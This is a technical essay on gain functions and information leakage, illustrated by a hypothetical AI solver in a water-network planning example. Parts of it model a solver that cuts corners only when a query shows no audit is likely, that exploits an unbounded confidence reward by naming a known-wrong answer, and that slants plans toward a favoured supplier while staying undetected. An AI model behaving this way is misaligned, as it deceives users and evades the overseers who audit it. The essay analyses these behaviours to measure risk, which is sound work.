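Some actions do worse than nothing when they turn out to be wrong, and a gain function can record this with a negative number. The difference still works with negative gains, but the ratio doesn't. Suppose each request costs the operator $60 to process, so that the expected gains of $40 and $50 become losses of $20 and $10. Reading the query still improves the expected result by $10, but the ratio is now 1/2, and its logarithm is minus 1 bit, as if the query had done harm. If processing costs $45 instead, the expected gains are minus $5 and plus $5, and their ratio is minus 1, which has no real logarithm.

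*An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) allows individual gains to be negative but requires that the best expected gain is never negative. A secret's vulnerability can then be 0, meaning "not vulnerable at all", but it can't be lower. One way to meet the requirement is to give the adversary the option of doing nothing, for a gain of 0.

Even with this requirement, the ratio can be undefined. Suppose a less scrupulous solver can either do the work properly, for a gain of 0, or cut corners, for a gain of 1 if nobody checks and minus 9 if the request is an audit. Before the query, an audit has probability 1/8, so cutting corners has an expected gain of 7/8 − 9/8 = −1/4, and the solver does the work properly. After a long query, an audit is more likely, so it still does the work properly. After a short query, an audit is impossible, so it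 cuts corners for a gain of 1. Averaged over the queries, the vulnerability rises from 0 to 1/2. The ratio would require dividing by zero, but the difference is 1/2, which means the query lets the solver get away with bad work half the time. An analyst who cared about the worst query instead of the average would take the higher of the two posterior results, as the definitions in Soares and colleagues also allow, and report a rise from 0 to 1.

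Negative gains are also essential to a theorem about how much gain functions can express. In the 2019 paper, Alvim and colleagues ask which of the growing number of vulnerability measures are reasonable. They start by requiring that a small change in the probabilities cause only a small change in vulnerability, and that an adversary who knows which of several priors the secret came from do at least as well, on average, as one who knows only their mixture. Every g-vulnerability in the permitted class meets both conditions. They prove that, conversely, every non-negative measure that meets both conditions is the g-vulnerability of some gain function, though that function may need an infinite list of actions. If the analyst averages over queries, the second condition is equivalent to requiring that leakage never be negative.

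The first condition excludes some adversaries, including those that require absolute certainty. For example, it excludes a solver that cuts corners when the chance of an audit is exactly zero but never when it is one in a billion, because an arbitrarily small change in probability takes its gain from 1 to 0. A large enough finite penalty can approximate this behaviour as closely as needed. With a penalty of 999 instead of 9, the solver cuts corners only if the chance of an audit is below one in a thousand.

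## Which gain functions describe guessing a user's purpose?

The solver in the water network could guess what each plan is for instead of choosing an appendix. The gain function would then define what counts as a good guess. Alvim and colleagues introduced gain functions in 2012 to model adversaries who benefit from guessing part of a secret, one of its properties, a value close to it, or the right value within some number of tries. A solver can guess at purposes in all of these ways, and a query that helps with one kind of guess can be useless for another.

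### Exact purposes, properties and categories

The strictest rule is the identity gain function:

g(w, x) = 1 if w = x, and 0 otherwise

It fits a solver whose plan for one purpose is useless for every other. The analyst doesn't have to judge which purposes resemble each other, but the leakage depends on how finely the analyst divides them. The water-network query leaks 0 bits under this rule. Suppose the analyst splits maintenance into pump repairs and pipe repairs, each with probability 1/4, and both kinds of crew still use the two forms equally often. The users are the same as before, and the query gives no hint about which kind of repair it is. But no purpose now starts with a probability above 1/4, and the solver does better to guess expansion whenever the query is short. Its chance of being right rises from 1/4 to 3/8, so the leakage is 0.58 bits.

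A solver may need only the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user is going to check its work. If f(x) is the true answer for purpose x, and the guess w is "yes" or "no", then

g(w, x) = 1 if w = f(x), and 0 otherwise

*Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an adversary who wants to know a person's gender but not who the person is. The gain function for this adversary also fits a solver's choice between two courses of action, such as whether to show the working.

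A yes-or-no question can divide the four purposes in the water network in seven ways. If both answers are equally valuable when correct, the query leaks nothing about any of these seven questions, because the answer that covers maintenance is always a best guess. The query does leak information if correctly spotting an audit is worth 7 and correctly ruling one out is worth 1. Before the query, both guesses have an expected gain of 7/8. After a short query, "no audit" is certain to be right and earns 1. After a long one, "audit" has an expected gain of 7/4. The average is 11/8, and the leakage is 0.65 bits.

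With more than two possible answers, the property becomes a category. The analyst sorts the purposes into groups that don't overlap, which mathematicians call a partition, and the solver names a group:

g(w, x) = 1 if purpose x belongs to category w, and 0 otherwise

This fits a solver that has one template for each category and sends the same plan to everyone in it. For the water network, the leakage is again zero for the same reason, no matter how the analyst groups the purposes.

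The choice of categories would matter with other users. Suppose a second city has users with the same habits as before, but all four purposes are equally common. The leakage for guessing the exact purpose is then 1 bit. An analyst might group maintenance with expansion, since both involve work on the pipes, and sale with audit, since both involve an assessment. The solver's chance of naming the right category then rises from 1/2 to 7/8, a leakage of 0.81 bits. Another analyst might group maintenance with audit, since both leave the network as it is, and expansion with sale, since both change its size or its owner. The chance then rises only to 5/8, a leakage of 0.32 bits.

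Both groupings are reasonable descriptions of the same four purposes. The choice between them should depend on what the solver would do next, with two purposes grouped together if the solver would do the same thing for both. The leakage calculated from a grouping by subject matter has no clear connection to anything the solver could do, although that grouping may be easier to justify to other people.

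Categories can also overlap. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) defines a *binary gain function* from any collection of sets of secrets. The adversary names one of the sets and gains 1 if it contains the secret. In the original water network, suppose the solver has one template that serves maintenance and expansion and another that serves maintenance, sale and audit. Each template suits 3/4 of users. Suppose also that only users served by the first template send short queries, and only users served by the second send long ones. Reading the query then raises the solver's chance of picking a suitable template from 3/4 to 1, so the leakage is log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits. The same query leaks nothing about any set of categories that don't overlap.

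### Guesses that come close

Categories make every mistake either harmless or total. A distance allows for mistakes in between:

g(w, x) = 1 − d(w, x)

where d(w, x) is 0 for a perfect guess and 1 for a useless one. Romanelli and Palamidessi note that gain functions built on distance are standard in research on location privacy, where an adversary who is off by a few metres has done nearly as well as one who is exactly right. The identity gain function is the special case in which any two different purposes are at distance 1. Categories are the case in which the distance is 0 within a group and 1 between groups.

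When gain depends on distance, the best guess may be one that is never exactly right. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues draw four possible locations at the corners of a square and a fifth point in the middle. If the corners are equally likely and the diagonal has length 1, a guess at any corner has an expected gain of about 0.40, while a guess at the middle always has a gain of 0.5. Similarly, a solver would write a compromise plan that is no user's first choice. An analyst who lists only the users' real purposes as possible guesses would leave out the compromise and underestimate what the solver can achieve.

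A gain function based on distance can also make the measured leakage much smaller. Suppose that users want a forecast of water demand for 2030, 2031 or 2032, each equally likely, and that the query reveals only whether the year is 2030. The chance of an exact guess rises from 1/3 to 2/3, so the query leaks 1 bit if only exact guesses count. But if demand grows by about 3% a year, a forecast for the wrong year is still nearly right, and its gain might be 0.97 if it is one year off and 0.94 if it is two years off. Before the query, the solver does best with 2031, which has an expected gain of 0.98. After it, the solver's gain is 1 if the year is 2030 and 0.985 on average otherwise, for an overall average of 0.99. The leakage is then log₂(0.99/0.98), or about 0.015 bits.

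Most of that reduction comes from the choice of zero. Suppose instead that a forecast two years off is worth 0 to the user and a forecast one year off is worth 1/2. The years are in the same order, and the two-year mistake is still twice as bad as the one-year mistake, but the expected gain now rises from 2/3 to 5/6. The leakage is then 0.32 bits, a third of the leakage for exact guesses. An analyst who reports a ratio therefore has to judge how bad the worst mistake is, as well as which purposes are close.

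In the water network, the query leaks nothing when guesses are scored by a distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one purpose to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Suppose the solver switches its guess from maintenance to a purpose at distance d from it. At least half the time the purpose is maintenance, and the switch takes the solver d further from the truth. The rest of the time, the switch brings it closer by at most d. Switching therefore never brings the solver closer to the truth on average, either before or after the query. This covers every case so far in which the leakage was zero, since exact guesses, evenly weighted yes-or-no questions and separate categories all correspond to distances of this kind.

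The table of appendices, which leaked 0.32 bits, also defines a distance, but the distance is asymmetric. A maintenance crew gains 1/4 from a demand forecast, whereas an expansion planner gains nothing from a valve list. Giving the valve list a gain of 1/4 for everyone outside maintenance makes the table symmetric. The valve list's expected gain is then 5/8 before the query and after either form of it, and no other appendix ever does better. The leakage drops to zero, so all 0.32 bits came from the asymmetry.

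Most real mistakes about purpose are probably asymmetric. A solver that mistakes a routine job for an audit wastes some effort on documentation, but the reverse mistake could lose its operator the contract. An analyst who chooses a symmetric distance because it is tidier could therefore report no leakage where there is some.

It is safer to base d(w, x) on how much worse off a user with purpose x would be with a plan made for purpose w than on how similar the two kinds of users' queries are. This loss has a unit, and it may differ when w and x are swapped. The channel already accounts for similarity between queries. If the gain function also includes it, the mistakes that the solver can't avoid automatically count as near misses, and the solver looks better informed than it is. In the water network, for example, query similarity would put sale and audit at distance 0, because both kinds of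 user always send the long form.

### Goals made of several conditions

A purpose often comes down to a list of conditions that the plan has to meet, and a solver can get some of them right. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested language models on planning problems in which the user's goal had two to six conditions. Each model saw some of the conditions, together with the plan the user expected, and had to name the complete goal. The researchers scored the answers in two ways. One score corresponds to the gain function

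g(w, x) = (number of conditions of x that w names) / (number of conditions of x)

and the other gives credit only if the answer contains every condition and nothing else, which is the identity gain function again. The two can be far apart. On problems about scheduling satellites, the model Qwen3.5-27B named 74% of the conditions but got the whole goal right only 12% of the time.

Which of these scores fits depends on whether a plan that meets only some of the conditions is still useful. Kawamoto and colleagues study secrets made of several parts, and they require a joint guess to be worthless exactly when at least one of its parts is worthless. Multiplying the gains for the parts meets this requirement, and it suits a water plan that fails if any pipe is overloaded. Adding the gains suits a plan whose sections are useful on their own.

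If partial credit carries no penalty for unneeded conditions, a solver can get full marks by naming every condition it can think of. Its gain would then be 1 both before and after the query, and the measured leakage would always be zero. Some models do name conditions that aren't needed. Sikes and Sreedharan counted these separately and found them in 82% of the answers that Mistral-Small-24B gave to one set of block-stacking problems, with an average of four.

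A penalty for unneeded conditions discourages the solver from naming every possible condition. Suppose the solver gains 1 for each condition it names correctly and loses c for each unneeded one. Naming a condition that has probability p then has an expected gain of p − c × (1 − p), which is positive when p is above c/(1 + c). The solver can decide whether to name each condition separately.

In the water network, suppose every plan must keep the water running. Maintenance also requires valves that a crew can reach, expansion requires spare capacity, and both sale and audit require itemised costs. The solver already knows the shared condition, so it gets no credit for naming it. If c is 1/2, a condition is worth naming when its probability is above 1/3. Before the query, only the valves qualify, with an expected gain of 1/2 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The query adds another 1/4 by raising the probability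 of a second condition to 1/2, either spare capacity if the query is short or itemised costs if it is long. The expected gain therefore doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, a leakage of 1 bit. If c is 1, no condition has an expected gain above zero before or after the query, so the query is worth nothing.

Giving credit for the shared condition would add 1 to both figures, making them 5/4 and 3/2. This would cut the leakage to 0.26 bits without changing what the solver learned. Sikes and Sreedharan also report results for only the conditions the model hadn't seen, which matters for the same reason. Counting only those conditions lowers Qwen's share on the satellite problems from 74% to 55%.

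It also matters whether the solver can choose which part to guess. In the database of 1,000 passwords, an adversary who wants any user's password gains 10 bits from the program that prints one at random. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues calculate that an adversary who wants one particular user's password gains only 1.016 bits, because the program usually prints somebody else's. Smith, in *Quantifying Information Leakage in Searchable Encryption*, applies a similar distinction to encrypted medical records, where an adversary might want a whole column of diagnoses or just some patient's disease. A solver that must satisfy one crucial condition is like the adversary who wants a particular user's password, so a high score on whichever conditions were easiest to guess would overstate what it knows.

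### Several guesses, or none

A solver that can prepare k different plans succeeds if any of them fits. Its action is a set w of at most k purposes:

g(w, x) = 1 if x is in w, and 0 otherwise

Allowing several tries gives a binary gain function whose sets overlap, so the argument about maintenance being the best guess no longer applies. In the water network, the chance of a correct guess with two tries rises from 3/4 to 7/8, a leakage of 0.22 bits. With three tries, it rises from 7/8 to 1, a leakage of 0.19 bits. With four tries, a correct guess is already certain, so the leakage is zero.

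The same function describes a solver that may ask up to k questions like "Is this for maintenance?", as long as the user answers only yes or no. If a user replies "No, we're selling it", that reveals the purpose, and the function would understate what the solver learns by asking. The function also gives the same gain for a correct guess on the last try as on the first. If users lose patience, the gain should also depend on how early the solver guesses correctly.

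When a wrong guess does harm, the solver may prefer not to guess. Write "pass" for the option of giving a plan that assumes nothing about the purpose:

g(w, x) = 1 if w = x, 0 if w is "pass", and −c otherwise

This is the same trade-off as with a single condition, so the solver should guess only when its best guess has a probability above c/(1 + c). If the penalty for a wrong guess equals the reward for a correct one, this threshold is 1/2. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the threshold is 9/10.

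Two of Smith's programs each leak about 61 bits of a 64-bit secret. The *truncating* program prints all but the last three bits, while the *all-or-nothing* program prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues use extra tries and penalties to distinguish the two programs.

| What the adversary may do | Expected gain, truncating program | Expected gain, all-or-nothing program |
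|---|---|---|
| Guess once | 1/8 (61 bits) | about 1/8 (61 bits) |
| Guess three times | 3/8 (61 bits) | about 1/8 (59.4 bits) |
| Guess once or pass, where a mistake costs 1 | 0 | 1/8 |

Three tries let the adversary cover three of the eight values that the truncating program leaves open, but they barely help against the all-or-nothing program. The adversary now succeeds three times as often against the truncating program, but the leakage in bits doesn't reflect this. It stays at 61 bits because three blind guesses are also three times as likely to succeed as one.

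A penalty of 1 for a wrong guess reverses the order. After the truncating program runs, any guess has a 1/8 chance of being right, so its expected gain is 1/8 − 7/8 = −3/4. The adversary therefore passes and gets nothing. After the all-or-nothing program runs, the adversary guesses only when the output reveals the secret, which earns 1/8 on average. The gain without either program is 0, so the comparison has to use differences rather than ratios. Even a mild penalty makes the all-or-nothing program the worse of the two. With a penalty c below 1/7, the adversary still guesses after the truncating program, but it expects only (1 − 7c)/8.

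How much a mistake matters may also depend on which guess the solver makes, in which case the most likely purpose can be a bad guess. Vargiamis (2021), in *Applications of the Theory of Quantitative Information Flow*, gives the example of a treasure worth $1,500 buried in one of six places. One place has a probability of 1/4, but digging there costs $400, so a search loses $25 on average. Another has a probability of only 1/8, but digging there costs $100, so a search earns $87.50 on average. Vargiamis then adds a row to the gain table for staying at home, with a value of $300, to represent a searcher who won't dig for less. Staying at home is now the best action. A solver's operator could set the value of "pass" in the same way, based on how well a general-purpose plan sells.

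In the water network, the option to pass doesn't help a solver that guesses the exact purpose, since its best guess has probability 1/2 before the query and after either form. The option can matter when the solver guesses whether a request is an audit. Without it, the query was worth nothing for this guess. With it, the query is still worth nothing if the penalty c is 3 or less, because the solver always says "no audit". When c is above 3, the solver passes after a long query, because a 1/4 chance of being wrong is too high. The query is then worth (c − 3)/8, which reaches 1/2 when c is 7. Above 7, the solver would pass on every request if it couldn't read the query, and the value stays at 1/2. The solver that cut corners only after short queries had a penalty of 9, so it was in this last range.

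## What if the solver ranks the possible purposes instead of picking one?

After a long query, the solver in the water network knows that the user isn't planning an expansion and that an audit is twice as likely as before. If it has to name one purpose, it still names maintenance, so this knowledge doesn't help. But many solvers don't have to choose one purpose so early. A solver can write a plan that partly suits several purposes, ask the user about each purpose in turn, starting with the most likely, or wait for the next message.

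In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model proposes things the user might intend, and the assistant keeps a weight for each. When a message arrives, the assistant updates the weights by Bayes' rule and uses them to decide whether to ask a question. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to output hypotheses about a user's goals with their probabilities, because the full calculation can be intractable.

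Suppose a user who sent the long form then asks for a total price, which people preparing a sale always do, auditors do half the time and maintenance crews do one time in eight. Multiplying each rate by the prior probability of that purpose gives 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so the probability of a sale rises to 4/7. A solver that had kept only its best guess, maintenance, couldn't make this update because it would have no probabilities for the other purposes.

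### Scoring an ordering

For a solver that tests its guesses in turn, an action is an ordering f of all the purposes. The gain is minus the position of the true one:

g(f, x) = −i, where x is in position i of f

The four purposes have 24 orderings, and the gain ranges from −1 if the true purpose comes first to −4 if it comes last. The best ordering goes from the most likely purpose to the least likely, as Massey noted for a codebreaker trying keys. If a less likely purpose came directly before a more likely one, swapping them would lower the true purpose's expected position by the difference between their probabilities.

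*Guessing entropy*, G(X), is the expected position of the truth in the best ordering. The prior g-vulnerability is therefore −G(X), and the posterior g-vulnerability is −G(X | Y), where G(X | Y) is the average over the queries. Alvim and colleagues subtract one from the other:

V_g(X | Y) − V_g(X) = G(X) − G(X | Y)

The right-hand side is *guessing-entropy leakage*, so this older measure is an additive g-leakage.

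In the water network, reading the query lowers the expected position of the true purpose from 1.875 to 1.625, so the leakage is a quarter of a guess. All of this comes from the long queries. After a short query, the original order (maintenance, expansion, sale, audit) is still optimal. After a long query, which occurs half the time, moving expansion to the end lowers the average position of the true purpose from 2.25 to 1.75.

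Like min-entropy leakage, guessing-entropy leakage can be zero even when beliefs change, if the same order stays best. With only two possible answers, as in the cancer test, the first guess determines the whole order, so ranking is no more sensitive than guessing once.

*Maximal Guesswork Leakage* allows the cost of a guess to be any function of its position that never falls and has no upper limit, so the cost need not grow in equal steps. If users lose patience quickly, for example, the cost might be the square of the position. The expected cost then falls from 4.625 to 3.125.

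A solver that cannot remember its earlier guesses cannot use a ranking, so it draws each guess at random, choosing purpose x with probability q(x). When x is the true purpose, it needs 1/q(x) guesses on average. It minimizes the expected number of guesses by making q(x) proportional to the square root of p(x), so before the query it guesses maintenance only 37% of the time, although half of all requests are for maintenance. The query reduces the expected number of guesses from 3.66 to 2.46. This saves 1.20 guesses, compared with a quarter of a guess for a solver with a memory, because the solver without a memory wastes so many guesses before the query.

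### How the logarithmic score gives Shannon leakage

The forgetful solver's action is a probability distribution that differs from its beliefs. If a solver instead reports its beliefs to somebody else, the score should reward honesty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) calls a score *strictly proper* if a forecaster maximises its expected score only by reporting exactly what it believes.

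The obvious score, the probability q(x) that the solver gave to the true purpose x, fails this test. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2022) studies gains that depend only on this probability, and q(x) itself is the simplest of them. A solver scored this way does best by putting probability 1 on the most likely purpose, however unsure it is. Its expected gain is then the probability of that purpose, so the leakage is the same as for a single exact guess.

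Taking the logarithm changes this:

g(q, x) = log₂ q(x)

To find the best report, start from the fact that ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, with equality only at z = 1. Set z = q(x) / p(x), multiply by p(x), and add up over the purposes that have a positive probability:

Σ p(x) × ln( q(x) / p(x) ) ≤ Σ ( q(x) − p(x) ) ≤ 0

The last step holds because the p(x) sum to 1 and the q(x) to at most 1. Splitting the logarithm and converting it to base 2 gives *Gibbs' inequality*:

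Σ p(x) × log₂ q(x) ≤ Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x)

The left-hand side is the expected score of report q, and the two sides are equal only when q = p. Honesty is therefore the best policy, and it earns the right-hand side, which is −H(X). The same argument applies to each posterior, so

V_g(X | Y) − V_g(X) = −H(X | Y) + H(X)

which is Shannon leakage. For the water network, it is −1.25 + 1.75 = 0.5 bits.

The half bit is also what the solver loses on average by ignoring the query. *Tunable Measures for Information Leakage and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs* (Liao, Kosut and colleagues, 2018) shows that a dishonest or mistaken report loses the relative entropy between the true distribution and the reported one. If the solver keeps reporting the prior after a short query, it gives expansion a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2. It then loses one bit whenever the purpose is expansion, which is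 half the time. After a long query, it makes the same mistake about sale and audit, and again loses half a bit on average.

Alvim and colleagues point out that this derivation stretches the definition of a gain function in two ways. First, the solver must have infinitely many possible reports. With finitely many, g-vulnerability is the highest of finitely many straight-line functions of the prior, so its graph has straight segments, whereas entropy curves everywhere. Second, losses must be unbounded, because a solver that gives the true purpose probability 0 scores minus infinity.

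Unlimited losses are harmless only if the solver's channel is exactly right. After a short query, the best report assigns probability 0 to both sale and audit. If one sale in a thousand starts with a short query, that report's expected score is minus infinity. A real solver also works from an incomplete list of purposes. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* notes that the possible intentions are too numerous to list, and that the probabilities a language model gives them often change with irrelevant features such as typos. Some researchers who train language models to state their confidence therefore clip the logarithmic score, according to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). Clipping limits the loss, but the resulting leakage is no longer exactly Shannon's.

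### The quadratic score

Another way to limit the losses is to use the *quadratic score*, also called the Brier score:

g(q, x) = 2 × q(x) − Σ q(z)²

where the sum runs over all the purposes z. The worst possible score is −1, for complete confidence in a wrong purpose. If the solver believes p and reports q, its expected score is

2 × Σ p(x) × q(x) − Σ q(x)² = Σ p(x)² − Σ ( p(x) − q(x) )²

The last sum is zero for an honest report and positive for any other. The g-vulnerability is therefore Σ p(x)², which is also the probability that two users picked at random have the same purpose. In the water network, it is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/64, or about 0.344, before the query. It is 0.5 after a short query and 0.375 after a long one, for an average of about 0.438.

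The additive leakage is about 0.094, which can't be compared directly with the leakage under the logarithmic score because the two scores have different units. The ratio of the vulnerabilities is 1.27, or 0.35 bits, but Gneiting and Raftery subtract 1 from the score, which makes both vulnerabilities negative and the ratio meaningless.

Leakage under the quadratic score, like Shannon leakage, is zero only when the query is independent of the purpose. The same is true for every strictly proper score. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the best expected value of such a score is a strictly convex function of the beliefs, so any query that ever changes the solver's beliefs has positive leakage. This property is one argument for Shannon leakage, but it doesn't favor the logarithmic score over other strictly proper scores.

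### What Shannon leakage pays for

Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by the statistician Mark Schervish that illustrates the difference between the two scores. For yes-or-no questions, a proper score is equivalent to a weighted mixture of two-action decisions, each with its own threshold.

Take a solver that is deciding whether to treat a request as an audit. Suppose that needless caution costs t and a missed audit costs 1 − t. The solver should then be cautious when the probability of an audit is above t. The query moves this probability from 1/8 to either 0 or 1/4, and what that is worth depends on the threshold:

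| Threshold t | Worth of reading the query |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1/200 |
| 1/10 | 1/20 |
| 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 1/4 or higher | 0 |

The solver that loses 9 if an auditor catches it cutting corners has a threshold of 1/10. A solver whose only goal is to answer the question correctly has a threshold of 1/2, so it gains nothing from the query.

The quadratic score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives threshold t the weight 1/(t × (1 − t)), which is about 25 times as high at 1/100 as at 1/2 and grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1. For the audit question, the leakage is 1/32 under the quadratic score and 0.14 bits under the logarithmic score. The operator can't determine from either figure how much a solver with one particular threshold gains from the query.

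Shannon leakage therefore suits a solver that is rewarded for accurate probabilities, even very small ones, such as one that supplies forecasts to many users facing different decisions. It gives the wrong value for a solver that is rewarded only when an action succeeds, because it counts improvements in belief that never change what the solver does. It ranked Smith's two programs in the wrong order for the same reason.

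If a solver's reward depends only on its final choice, the gain function should score that choice, even when the solver assigns probabilities to the possible purposes. Keeping probabilities therefore isn't enough to make Shannon leakage the right measure. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) separates a model's beliefs about a user's preferences, the expected utilities it derives from them, and its final choice. Many different beliefs lead to the same choice, so a model can choose as a Bayesian would without holding the right beliefs.

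*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning scores answers only as right or wrong. This doesn't penalise guessing, and it often makes a model's confidence less accurate. Adding a Brier score for the model's stated confidence to the reward improved calibration, and the researchers prove that the combined reward favours answers that are accurate and well calibrated. The proof covers any bounded proper score, so it doesn't cover the logarithmic score, which is unbounded.

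The water network shows what can go wrong when the confidence score is unbounded. Suppose the solver earns 1 for naming the right purpose, plus the logarithmic score of its stated confidence in that name. After a short query, it can name maintenance with confidence 1/2, for an expected reward of 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. It does better to name "audit", which it knows is wrong, with confidence 0, because that earns 0. If a penalty equal to the squared error of the confidence replaces the logarithmic score, naming maintenance earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, so the honest answer earns more. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* demonstrates exploits of confidence rewards on practical datasets.

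Liao and colleagues connect the two kinds of reward with a single setting, α. At α = 1, the adversary is rewarded by the logarithmic score. As α rises, the best report becomes proportional to p(x) raised to the power α, so it gives less weight to unlikely purposes, and in the limit it includes only the most likely one. For the water network, the leakage is 0.5 bits at α = 1, 0.34 at α = 2, 0.06 at α = 10, and 0 in the limit, so the half bit and the zero that seemed to contradict each other are the two ends of one scale. *A Generalized Leakage Interpretation of Alpha-Mutual Information* interprets α as a measure of the adversary's attitude to risk, with aversion falling as α rises and disappearing in the limit.

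### Scores that count only the top of the list

A score that covers the whole list can depend mostly on purposes the solver would never reach. In *The science of guessing*, Bonneau found an extreme case in 32 million passwords leaked from the gaming site RockYou. More than twenty users seem to have chosen random 128-bit strings. These passwords alone push the guessing entropy above 2¹⁰⁶, although no attacker would make that many guesses and most of the other passwords are far easier to find.

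Bonneau prefers measures for attackers who give up. One is the chance of success within a fixed number of guesses, which is the gain function for k tries. Another counts the guesses an attacker makes before succeeding or stopping. If the attacker stops after k guesses, this corresponds to a gain of minus the position, or −k if the position is greater than k. The two can disagree about the same query:

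| Measure for the water network | Before the query | After the query |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the truth is in the first two places | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| Expected guesses, stopping after two | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected guesses, stopping after three | 1.75 | 1.625 |
| Expected guesses, never stopping early | 1.875 | 1.625 |

A solver that may ask two questions succeeds more often if it has read the query, but it doesn't ask fewer questions. Its operator should measure the success rate if a correct plan matters most, and the number of questions if the questions annoy users.

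Bonneau also describes the number of guesses an attacker needs to reach a chosen chance of success. Averaging this number over queries does not produce a g-leakage. Suppose the solver wants to be at least 85% sure of having covered the right answer to "Is this an audit?". Before the query, "no" is enough, because its probability is 7/8. After a short query, "no" is certain, but after a long one its probability is only 3/4, so the solver has to prepare for both answers. The average rises from 1 guess to 1.5, as if reading the query had made the solver worse off. This happens because the solver must reach 85% after every query instead of on average. A g-leakage cannot be negative, so no gain function can reproduce this measure.

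The choice among these scores also matters for real data. Bonneau studied nearly 70 million Yahoo passwords and estimated that they provided less than 10 bits of security against an online attacker who tries a few common passwords on many accounts, but about 20 bits against an offline attacker who can run through a large dictionary.

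## How can a gain function describe steering what the user does?

A solver that guesses or ranks purposes gains by being right about the user. A solver can also gain from what the user does next, without having to name a purpose. In that case, its actions w are the answers it could send, and g(w, x) is its gain from sending answer w to a user with purpose x. The appendix table also scored actions instead of guesses, but by how useful the user found them rather than by what the solver gained.

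### Choosing among acceptable answers

Many technical problems have more than one acceptable answer. Suppose two plans for the water network cost the same and meet every constraint in the query. The *plain* answer uses standard valves that any supplier sells. The *slanted* answer uses valves that only one supplier makes, and the solver prefers its users to buy from that supplier. A user who checks the plans against the constraints will accept either one. The solver can therefore influence what the city buys without breaking a rule or writing anything false.

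Kumar and Garrabrant worried that a system might tailor its design to win the engineers' approval at the expense of quality. A stricter check on quality wouldn't help here, because both plans are good.

The user's purpose affects which slant will work. A maintenance crew orders the valves that its plan lists, while someone preparing a sale may pay more attention to the cost of the pipes. A solver with several slanted answers might therefore send these users different ones. The purpose also affects the risk, because an auditor may solve the problem independently and ask why the solver didn't choose the standard valves. For simplicity, suppose there is only one slanted answer, and that it works equally well on everyone except auditors.

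### Building the payoff table

An analyst can build the gain of each answer from three estimates: the value to the solver of the answer's effect on the user, e(w, x); the chance that somebody detects the slant, d(w, x); and the solver's loss from being caught, c(w, x).

g(w, x) = e(w, x) − d(w, x) × c(w, x)

The plain answer has no effect of the kind the solver wants and nothing to detect, so its gain is 0 for every purpose. The slanted answer might look like this:

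| Purpose | Effect on the user | Chance of detection | Cost of being caught | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: maintenance | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| B: expansion | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| C: sale | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| D: audit | 0 | 9/10 | 10 | −9 |

An auditor buys no valves, so the effect in the last row is 0 and only the risk of being caught remains. If users who discover a slant also return the valves, the penalty for being caught should include the lost effect.

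The calculation uses only the last column, so an audit that catches the slant 9% of the time, at a cost of 100, would give the same −9. If the solver were disproportionately averse to the larger cost, the cost column would need a higher figure, because g-vulnerability only averages the gains.

The gains and results are the same as for the solver that cut corners. Without the query, the solver does best by giving the plain answer, and its average gain is 0. Seeing the query lets it slant its answer when the query is short, which raises its average gain to 1/2.

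Reading the query lets the solver steer the half of users who send the short form, even though it does not help the solver guess the purpose, or even whether there is an audit.

An analyst could add 9 to every gain to avoid negative numbers. The solver's best expected gain would then rise from 9 to 9.5, a ratio of only 1.06, while the difference would still be 1/2.

### The value of information

Decision theorists studied this difference long before anyone called it leakage. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) defines the *value of information* as the best expected utility with the information minus the best expected utility without it. This is the formula for additive g-leakage, with "utility" in place of "gain" and "state of nature" in place of "secret".

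*A Generalized Leakage Interpretation of Alpha-Mutual Information* cites a 1961 textbook by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer for the idea, while *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) credits Ronald Howard with the first definition, in 1966. In 1962, the statistician Morris DeGroot reached the same quantity by starting from uncertainty instead of decisions.

An analyst can read the same figure from a table that adds up p(x) × C(x, y) × g(w, x) over the purposes:

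| Answer | Short query | Long query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slanted | 1/2 | −3/4 | −1/4 |

A solver that cannot read the query has to pick one row, and the better row totals 0. A solver that can read it picks the better entry in each column, for a total of 1/2 + 0 = 1/2. The philosopher Brian Skyrms points out that the two formulas differ only in whether the maximum comes before or after the sum over observations.

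DeGroot began with an *uncertainty function*, which gives a number to each state of belief. According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), DeGroot defined the information in an observation as the average fall in this number, and noted that the function has to be concave for the fall never to be negative. Shannon entropy is one such function. The slanting solver has another. Write p for the probability of an audit. If the solver always knew whether it faced an audit, it would gain 1 − p on average. Without knowing, it gains either 0 from the plain answer or 1 − 10p from the slanted one, whichever is more. Its uncertainty is the shortfall:

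U(p) = min(1 − p, 9p)

Before the query, p is 1/8 and the shortfall is 7/8. It falls to 0 after a short query and is 3/4 after a long one, for an average of 3/8. The fall is 7/8 − 3/8 = 1/2, the same as before. The calculation also gives a ceiling: perfect knowledge would be worth 7/8 to this solver, and the query supplies a little over half of that. (Shannon leakage for the same query is also 0.5, but this is a coincidence, since one figure is in bits and the other is in units of the solver's gain.)

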